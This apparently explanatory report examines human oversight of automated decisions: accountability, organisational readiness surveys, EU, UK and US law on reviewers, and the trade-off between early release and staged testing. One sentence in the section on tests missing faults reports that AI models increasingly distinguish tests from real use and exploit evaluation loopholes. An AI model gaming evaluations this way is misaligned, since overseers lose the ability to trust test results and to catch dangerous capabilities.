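But there is also a strong case for holding individuals accountable. If nobody answers for a decision, people who knew better can use the system as an excuse. In 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people referred to it by the Robodebt inquiry had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it prepared the cabinet submission, and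 another had misled the Ombudsman. An inquiry that blamed only the software or the departments' culture would have missed this. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, but that doesn't settle whether they made bad decisions.

Elish objects to blaming people for what they could not control, so her idea is compatible with holding these officials responsible. Cases of shared fault are harder. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of Uber's self-driving car could probably have prevented it if she had been watching the road instead of a television show. US investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against such inattention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company.

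A fair review is based on what each person knew, what they had the authority and time to do, and whether they hid anything. By that standard, the insurer's reviewer is blameless, but a head of claims who saw the complaint figures and waited until the end of the quarter to act would bear some blame.

### How prepared are organisations?

Many people who work on technology risk don't know how their own organisation would respond to an incident. ISACA (2026), an international association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those and related fields:

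| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How quickly could you halt an AI system after a security incident? | 56% did not know; 32% said within an hour; 7% said longer |
| Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm? | 28% said the board or executives; 20% did not know |
| Could your organisation investigate a serious incident and explain it to leaders or regulators? | 43% were highly confident; 27% had little or no confidence |

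IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) reports from the same poll that a further 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Some of these organisations may have good procedures that the respondent had never needed, but a procedure is of little use if the employee who sees the alarm has never heard of it. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from showing a gap.

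Another survey gives a more favourable picture of ownership. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents a 2025 survey of business leaders, conducted with McKinsey, in which only 5% said that no business function was primarily responsible for AI governance, down from 9% a year earlier. The two results can both be right, because an organisation may assign AI governance to its security department without naming anyone who can stop the claims system. Organisations also became less confident in how they handle incidents. The share that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that said it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. Only 8% had reported an incident in either year, so these ratings may come from a small group.

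Public counts of AI incidents are rising. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The count is not adjusted for increases in AI use or press coverage, so it does not show that AI systems became 55% more dangerous. Editors check each submission by hand, and Stanford HAI notes that coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The total also includes frauds that use faked videos, which have little to do with how an organisation supervises its own decisions. The insurer's 370 wrong refusals would probably never appear in the database unless one of the travellers went to a newspaper.

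## What does the law require of human oversight?

None of the main European, British or American rules on automated decisions sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The European Union's two laws on the subject treat reviewers in opposite ways. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must appoint human overseers and still meet its other duties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a decision is exempt from the special rules for automated decisions if a reviewer is meaningfully involved, which gives firms a reason to present a mere sign-off as a real review.

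### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applications, scores borrowers or prices life and health insurance. Travel claims are not on the list, so these requirements would probably not apply to the hypothetical insurer's claims system, but they would apply to a tool the insurer used to choose among job applicants.

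A *provider* develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), an employer can become a provider by building an agent to sift CVs or putting its brand on another company's high-risk system. The same article quotes draft European Commission guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so an employer can't avoid the duties by having a recruiter sign every rejection.

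Four articles cover most of what the Act requires of oversight:

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it safely |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint capable overseers; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months; tell people when it helps to decide about them |
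| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and correct the fault |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". A recruiter who knows the job well but needs her manager's permission to override a score would lack authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

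The European Commission's *Article 14* also covers automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that this puts the duty mainly on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The objection seems right, because a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has 20 seconds or ten minutes to review the system's output.

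For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

After a sale, the provider has to keep checking the system. The purpose, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, is to find out when the system needs immediate correction. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* shows that the provider can use data from deployers or other sources. If an employer never recorded when its recruiters overrode the system, the provider would have little to analyse.

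Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women could require a report even if it injures nobody. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reports. But the deadline starts only once the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it doesn't help an organisation notice a fault sooner.

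A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If it rolls back to an earlier version to protect people, it should keep an untouched copy of the faulty one.

### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Articles 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

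The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. However, they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed, so providers will probably have little to report before December 2027.

Many older systems will remain outside the rules even then. If a provider lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before the deadline, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their high-risk systems into line. The exemption makes some sense for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it gives software providers a reason to release early and then avoid major improvements. A vendor that rebuilds its model every few months would soon lose the exemption.

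The July regulation also weakened the duty, already in force, to ensure that staff understand the AI they use. Organisations must now "support the development" of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. But the regulation also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias under strict conditions. This may allow some employers to compare rejection rates between ethnic groups for the first time.

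### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

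Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the meaning of "solely". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 through token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

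The judges were concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The woman would have to ask the lender how the score worked, and the lender generally wouldn't know. After SCHUFA, a bank employee's formal decision at the end of the process does not by itself keep the earlier, automated step outside Article 22. The court did not specify how heavily the lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. The case also involved a score that one company supplied to another, so the reasoning applies less directly to an insurer whose staff review its own system.

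The July regulation amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but it did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of when automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. Firms that want to use that exception should follow the proposal's progress.

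### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, but the complaint came from more than 170 drivers in France. The French data protection authority, CNIL, also worked on the case. According to its statement *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber had suspended accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers with blocked accounts could not earn anything through the platform.

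PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), the regulator found that Uber committed a second breach by not telling drivers that software was making these decisions about them. The regulator says both breaches have stopped.

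Uber is appealing the fine. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed an account permanently without human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The decision shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer, but it gives little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do, because the regulator found no human involvement. An earlier ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, from April 2023, is more useful for that. It concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud after staff in Kraków looked at their cases. The court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, so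 the court did not accept their presence as proof that they had made the decisions.

Drivers may also test Article 22 on decisions that nobody would expect a person to make one at a time. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch court document, the claimants allege that Uber breaks the law when software sets each driver's fare and allocates rides. No human could review every ride without keeping passengers waiting too long.

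### The United Kingdom

Britain has kept a version of the GDPR but relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. EU law bans significant automated decisions, with some exceptions, while the UK now generally allows them with safeguards. The UK keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Under the safeguards, an organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

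The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning software that evaluates a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The definition matters in practice because most of the employers who gave evidence to the ICO had thought their tools only supported decisions.

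Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered this question in September 2026 and concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. It also recommends an AI law with prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. These are recommendations to the government and have no legal force.

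Crick, who advises a government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. He also counts the person affected by the decision as part of the system. A traveller who doesn't know that software refused her claim has no reason to ask for a human review.

### State and federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate particular decisions. A California law in force since January 2025 prohibits health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make these decisions.

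That law does not specify how careful the physician's review must be. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that it used the process to check routine claims after patients had received treatment.

California's privacy regulator has a more detailed test of human involvement in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use software in place of human judgment for these decisions must meet new duties, such as notifying people in advance. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score would fail the second requirement,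 even if she had the authority to change the decision.

Federal guidance for banks, which is not binding law, concentrates on the model rather than the individual case. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a version that does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Effective challenge still fills a gap in rules about reviewers, because someone who reads one loan application at a time may never discover that the model is wrong about a whole group.

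### Twenty seconds per refusal

Suppose the hypothetical insurer has reviewers check each of its 2,000 daily refusals before sending it. They spend an average of 20 seconds on each refusal and confirm 99%. The reviews take about 11 hours of work a day and cost roughly €670. At six minutes per refusal, the insurer would need 25 reviewers and spend €12,000 a day.

A refusal affects the traveller's rights under her contract, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies unless the reviewers are meaningfully involved. After SCHUFA, their 99% agreement rate with the system seems to count against meaningful involvement, but high agreement can also mean that the system is accurate.

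The reviewers overturn 20 refusals a day, and the most they could be catching depends on how many of the 2,000 are wrong:

| Share of refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals a day | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 100%, but reviewers also overturn at least 10 correct refusals |
| 1% | 20 | 100% |
| 3% | 60 | 33% |
| 10% | 200 | 10% |

At the insurer's usual error rate of 3%, the reviewers miss at least 40 wrong refusals a day. A random audit of 500 confirmed refusals would then find at least about ten errors. Deliberately planting errors would be a more direct way to measure what share the reviewers catch.

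Hennis proposes that reviewers should depart from the system "often enough to prove the route is real". That works poorly for an accurate system, and reviewers who knew about it could pass by overturning a few refusals at random. A better test would be whether the system's recommendation changes their decisions. The insurer could take 400 claims that the system would refuse, mix them with claims it would pay, and hide the recommendation on a randomly chosen half. If reviewers refuse 98% of the 200 without seeing the recommendation and 99% of the 200 with it, they are mostly following the evidence. If they refuse 70% without it and 99% with it, the system is deciding many of the claims.

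An average review time of 20 seconds per case could mean that reviewers spend five seconds on each of 1,900 simple refusals and five minutes on each of 100 difficult ones. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can see that a flight landed 12 minutes late when the policy requires three hours, but can't judge whether a medical certificate justifies a cancelled holiday. The insurer's logs can show whether reviewers spend longer on the hard claims and whether they open the documents. A reviewer who never opens the boarding pass cannot have considered all the relevant data, even if her decision is right.

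The AI Act, the European guidelines and the Californian test all require reviewers to have authority. Managers should also be able to show that a reviewer can overturn a refusal without asking permission, that her targets allow for the extra minutes this takes, and that she can contact an airline. A job description that grants authority is weak proof if nobody has ever used that authority on a difficult claim.

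If the insurer has none of this evidence, it should assume that the refusals are automated. The Amsterdam court was unwilling to assume in Uber's favour when such evidence was missing. The insurer could then stop the 20-second checks, tell travellers that software decides, and offer a proper review to anyone who asks. If one in ten asked, 200 reviews at six minutes each would cost €1,200 a day. British law would generally allow this arrangement, but in the EU the insurer would first have to qualify for one of the three exceptions. Travellers who didn't ask would get no individual check, so the insurer would still need its random audits to find out how many of them it had wrongly refused.

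## Should an organisation adopt early and correct, or test first?

The law leaves the timing of many releases to the organisation. The hypothetical insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the insurer could give a new version all 10,000 daily claims tomorrow or spend a month testing it. "Innovate, monitor and control" favours releasing it now. The case for doing so depends on all four of these premises: use reveals faults that tests miss, delay has drawbacks, someone will notice the faults, and the organisation can undo the harm. If nobody notices the faults, for example, an early release only spreads the harm.

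### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the underlying problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the same tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

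In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, too much else depended on cars to change them easily.

A company can face the same dilemma on a smaller scale. In the first week, the insurer could easily switch off its claims system, but it would not know how the system treats unusual claims. Three years later, it has a long record of the system's mistakes, but switching the system off is much harder because the insurer has let most of its claims staff go and promised customers an answer within a minute.

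Collingridge advised people to respond to this problem by making decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his advice to monitoring and searching for errors. Collingridge also recommended keeping alternatives available and choosing technology that still performs acceptably when something goes wrong. For the insurer, this could mean keeping enough trained staff to decide urgent claims by hand.

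Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some forecast of the mistakes, which may turn out to be rare or trivial. He thinks people can usually predict consequences to some degree, and that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. The insurer can make a partial forecast. It knows its current error rate and what an average error costs, so it can estimate what a spare team is worth.

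*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) answers the dilemma with the closest scholarly parallel to "innovate, monitor and control". Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually, monitoring its effects on society and using the results to improve it. He traces the idea to thinkers such as the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured social experiments in a limited part of society, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who recommended small steps and learning from error. Their work supports learning from use, but gives little support to releasing a system everywhere at once.

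### Use reveals what tests miss

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, argues that governments should generally allow experiments with new technology, because only experience reveals certain problems and how to correct them. Rules made in advance can target harms that never occur and miss ones that nobody expected. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser give the example of early railway authorities, who worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

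Testing the most capable AI models has also become harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This supports the premise that tests miss faults, but it makes early release riskier, because a dangerous capability could go undetected until the model is in use.

Organisations could have found many well-known faults before release. A second person checking Knight Capital's installation could have prevented its trading losses. Hospitals could have run Epic's sepsis model on their own past records before it sent any alerts. Government lawyers had questioned the legality of Robodebt's income averaging before the scheme began. In all three cases, a check would have cost far less than finding the fault after release.

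The premise therefore justifies early release only as a way to find faults that cheap tests would miss. The insurer can run a new version overnight on last month's 15,000 audited claims. If it made twice as many errors as the current one, the test would clearly show it. The test would not reveal a fault that depends on something new, such as an airline changing its flight numbers next week.

### Delay has costs

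Thierer also argues that people overlook the benefits they lose by waiting. For example, if an update would halve the insurer's errors, each day of delay allows 150 avoidable errors, which cost €30,000 in total. A breast-screening programme that postponed the kind of AI support tested in Sweden would have found fewer cancers in the meantime.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the benefits of AI are as uncertain as its harms, and that society can always speed up later. They want regulators to review and approve AI systems during development and again before deployment. They defend a "maximin" strategy of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

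Maximin would be a poor rule for routine updates. The insurer would keep its old version forever, since the worst imaginable update is always worse than the system it has. Arbel and colleagues avoid this result by applying maximin where there is a substantial risk of catastrophe. They think AI as a technology poses such a risk. Thierer also accepts strict precautions against some harms, such as those that are irreversible, catastrophic or directly life-threatening, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. He thinks the vast majority of AI systems do not pose risks of this kind.

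Much of their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is. Thierer's view fits a system that handles flight delays, but Arbel and colleagues have a much better case when a model might help someone make a biological weapon, because correcting the system later could not repair the damage.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments need not choose between acting now and waiting, because they can revise their rules as they learn. They point out that not acting is itself a decision, and admit that rules tend to persist even when there is evidence for changing them. Companies' rules can persist in the same way. An insurer that postpones an update "until we know more" should set a date for the decision and specify what it will find out by then.

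### Someone will notice the fault

Thierer prefers to deal with most failures after they happen, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. Arbel and colleagues doubt this is enough. Victims may be unable to recognise a harm or trace it to a particular company, courts are likely to have too few resources, and penalties may be too small to deter anyone. For instance, only one in ten of the travellers affected by the insurer's renumbered flights would have complained.

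A quiet month is reassuring only if the organisation would probably have noticed a fault. Let *p* be the chance of a serious fault before the month begins and *q* the chance that monitoring would reveal it. If nothing turns up, the remaining chance of a fault is:

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Suppose the chance of a fault, *p*, is 20%. If monitoring would catch the fault 80% of the time, a month with no fault detected lowers the estimated chance to about 5%. The estimate falls only to 18% if monitoring would catch the fault 10% of the time, so the organisation has learned almost nothing.

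Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for fixed rules, which are like guardrails in that they work only if the route is known in advance. They want regulators to require a "leash" instead, meaning that each firm would have to identify what could go wrong with its AI, monitor for it, act on what it finds and possibly let outsiders audit its work. They would make these requirements stricter where more harm is possible.

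Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that similar rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, though this does not show that they would work for AI. Their proposal also protects people only if someone keeps supervising the AI, and human attention often fails in practice. They suggest that regulators could require a firm to test an AI tool before using it, by comparing its mistakes with those of the people who now do the work.

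### The organisation can undo the harm

An organisation should ask separately whether it can stop using a system and whether it can repair the harm the system has already done. A lender might return to an earlier version of its software within minutes, but compensation could not make up for the loss of a home after a wrongly refused mortgage, whereas it could repair most of the damage from the renumbered flights.

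It can also become difficult to stop using a system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to remove them even if they turn out to harm learning. The insurer would have a similar problem if it no longer had anyone who could decide claims without its system.

### Two economic models of adoption

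Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that can switch its industries to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to adopt gradually at first and then faster.

In one example from the model, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls only to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption here because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage.

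These figures describe a disaster across a whole economy, so they don't show how long an insurer should test an update that it can withdraw in an afternoon. Acemoglu and Lensman also advise caution in interpreting their results.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes the first model's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

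Suppose a technology brings €1 million of benefit a year for two years, but may also do €4 million of damage a year. If nobody can learn whether it is harmful during that time, adopting it makes sense only when the chance of harm is below 25%. The threshold is higher if full use in the first year would reveal any harm and society could then stop. At a 30% chance of harm, the first year loses €200,000 on average. However, there is a 70% chance of gaining €1 million safely in the second year. That chance is worth €630,000 today if next year's money counts for 90% of this year's. With these numbers, early adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm.

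Gans compares adoption in the first period with what would be best if no learning were possible:

| | Society can stop using it | Society cannot stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm shows only in use** | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the outlook is good; perhaps adopt a little, to learn, if it is poor |
| **Harm shows without use** | No change | Adopt more slowly if the outlook is good; no change if it is poor |

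A "good" outlook here means that the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. The two models are compatible because Acemoglu and Lensman accept that trying a technology in a few industries might help society learn.

Gans's argument applies better to the insurer's rare faults than to its common ones. A fault that affects 1 claim in 10,000 would turn up about once a day at full use but only once in 20 days if the new version decided 5% of claims, so wider use speeds up learning. For a common fault, the number of audits limits learning. The insurer can check 500 decisions a day whether the new version makes 500 or 10,000, so a small release reveals about as much as a full one and does far less damage.

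### The insurer's update

Suppose the insurer has a new version of its system that passed tests on old claims. The insurer can use it for every claim immediately or for only 5% of claims for a week. The update will either halve the errors, from 300 a day to 150, or double them to 600 because of a problem the old claims could not reveal.

A bad update costs an extra €60,000 a day at full use and €3,000 a day at 5% use. The insurer's audit has about a 75% chance of detecting a doubling each day, so detection takes 1/0.75, or 1.33 days, on average. The expected loss is €80,000 at full use and €4,000 at 5%, so limiting a bad update to 5% use saves an expected €76,000.

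A good update saves €30,000 a day at full use. Holding it to 5% forgoes €28,500 of that each day, or about €200,000 over the week. If *p* is the chance that the update is bad, holding back pays when:

p × €76,000 > (1 − p) × €199,500

Testing first is better only when *p*, the probability that the update is bad, is above about 72%. Below that, the insurer should release the update even if it is more likely to be bad than good, because it would probably catch a bad update within two days, whereas holding back a good one would cost it a week of savings.

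The answer changes considerably if one of the conditions changes:

| Condition | Holding back pays if the chance of a bad update exceeds |
|---|---|
| A week at 5%, as above | 72% |
| One day at 5% instead of a week | 33% |
| A 10% daily chance of detection instead of 75% | 40% |
| Each extra error costs €5,000 instead of €200 | About 10% |

A one-day trial is easier to justify because it has a 75% chance of catching the fault and delays a good update by only a day. When detection is slow, holding back is worthwhile at a lower *p*, although a bad update would still have about a 48% chance of going unnoticed through the week.

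The last row assumes that the errors a bad update adds are much worse than those a good update removes. For example, a bad update might refuse emergency medical claims, while a good one mostly corrects small mistakes about flight delays. If every error cost €5,000, both sides of the comparison would grow 25-fold and the threshold would still be 72%. Higher stakes therefore justify caution only if the possible harm grows more than the possible benefit.

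The calculation assumes that auditors check all 500 of the new version's daily decisions and that the insurer withdraws a bad update at the end of the day the alarm goes off. Auditing the old version as well would cost another €3,000 a day. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the insurer recovers none of the losses. The least realistic assumption is that an update is simply good or bad. An update that halves errors overall but doubles them for a small airline would look like a success in the audit.

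### Who bears the risk?

A bad update might not show up in the insurer's accounts, or might even raise its profits. If all 300 extra errors were wrongful refusals of €200 claims, the insurer would pay out €60,000 less each day until travellers complained. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. The wrong industries may also adopt first, because a use that is very harmful to society can cost the firm little.

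Suppose each extra error costs €5,000 in total, but the insurer counts only €200. It would apply the 72% threshold when the correct one is about 10%. It would then immediately release an update that has a 30% chance of being bad, although holding it back would be better once the travellers' losses are included. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of a risky technology or temporarily keeping it out of the industries where it could do the most harm. Within a company, someone outside the department that benefits from the savings could set the cost per error.

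The people who bear the risk have usually not agreed to it. Van de Poel argues against requiring their informed consent, as medical trials do, because any one person could then veto a technology that benefits many. He instead adapts four broader principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being fair. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies his framework to employees, for whom the risks of a new system also become clear only gradually. In the insurer's case, these principles would support telling travellers about the trial, giving them an easy way to appeal and compensating them for mistakes.

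### Which features should decide?

Five features do most to settle the choice, as three different systems show:

| Feature | Update to flight delay claims | Mortgage decisions | Sepsis alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Usually about €200 | Possible loss of a home | Possible death |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, with money | Often not | No |
| Speed of detection | Days for common faults | Years for defaults; perhaps never for wrong refusals | Slow, unless staff check the records |
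| Can exposure be limited? | Yes, to a share of claims | Yes, to a share of applicants | Yes, to one ward |
| Who bears the risk, and who benefits? | Travellers bear wrong refusals; the insurer and travellers share the benefit | Applicants bear wrong refusals; much of the benefit goes to the lender | Patients bear most of the risk and receive most of the benefit |
| Sensible choice | Test on old claims, then release quickly | Test thoroughly, then start small | Test on the hospital's own records before any alert reaches staff |

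Limiting exposure helps in all three cases, but it cannot replace detection. If a lender tries a faulty model on 5% of applicants for a month, sees no complaints and then extends it to everyone, the lender has only postponed most of the harm.

Early adoption is therefore reasonable for the flight delay update, provided the insurer runs the inexpensive tests first and counts the travellers' losses as well as its own. The case for testing first is much stronger for mortgages and sepsis, because the organisation may find an error late and be unable to repair it. But delay also harms patients if the sepsis alerts would save lives, so a hospital should test the model promptly and use it once it has performed well on the hospital's own records.

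## How does a staged release work, and what does it miss?

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can harm, because the version receives more cases only after it passes a check. But the checks can catch only faults that affect something the organisation measures and that appear before the next increase in cases.

### From old claims to full use

The hypothetical insurer could release a new version of its claims system in six stages:

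| Stage | What the insurer learns | Who is exposed | What must be true before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past claims | Whether the new version repeats known kinds of error | Nobody | It makes no more errors than the current version, overall or on any large group of claims |
| Shadow running | How it handles today's claims | Nobody | Where the versions disagree, the new one is right at least as often; it keeps up at the busiest hour |
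| Staff use | Whether people understand its reasons and can override it | Employees with travel claims of their own | Staff can correct its mistakes, and no serious error remains unexplained |
| 5% of live claims | How travellers respond | 500 claimants a day | The error rate passes a test agreed in advance; engineers have rehearsed a rollback |
| 25%, then 50% | Smaller differences in quality; the strain on reviewers | 2,500, then 5,000 claimants a day | No large group of claims does worse; escalated claims stay within the reviewers' capacity |
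| Full use | Rare and slow faults | Everyone | Monitoring continues, and the old version stays ready |

Managers should set these conditions before they see any results. If they agreed to stop at an error rate of 3.5% and the trial shows 3.7%, a written limit makes the result harder to explain away. Jönsson and colleagues describe a similar sequence, from proof of concept to a basic product to full rollout, with a threshold for each step. They treat the thresholds as provisional because an organisation can confirm a system's value only in everyday work. They therefore give the most weight to evidence from after release.

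Employees are convenient but unrepresentative first users. They know the policy, fill in the forms properly and can walk over to an engineer when something looks odd. Their few claims may expose a confusing screen but provide little information about the error rate.

Once live use begins, software should randomly assign each traveller, rather than each claim, to one of the two versions, so that a traveller's claims from the same trip go to the same version.

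### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version decides the same claims as the current version, but only the current version's decisions take effect. Suppose the two disagree about whether to pay 400 of a day's 10,000 claims. Reviewers check those 400, at a cost of €2,400, without knowing which version made which decision. If the new version was right on 250 and the current one on 150, the new version makes 100 fewer errors a day. Reviewers can ignore the other 9,600 claims for this comparison, because the versions are either both right or both wrong about each of them.

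Shadow running can also produce cleaner evidence than live use. If a hospital records a sepsis model's alerts without showing them to staff, the alerts cannot prompt the tests and antibiotics that later count as proof of sepsis.

However, a shadow test cannot reveal how people react to the new version's decisions, because those decisions never take effect. The insurer would not discover that travellers misunderstand the new refusal letters, or that fraudsters have learned which claims the new version pays without question. Agents are even harder to test this way. An agent that rearranges a trip needs the hotel's reply before it can choose its next step, so the test has to simulate that reply.

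### Why daily checks mislead

Managers running a live trial will want to check the results every day, but repeated checks cause false alarms, as they do in monitoring. With a standard test that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, ten checks of the growing data raise the total risk to about 19%. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a team that increases the new version's share as soon as the figures look safe will sometimes promote a bad version after a lucky day.

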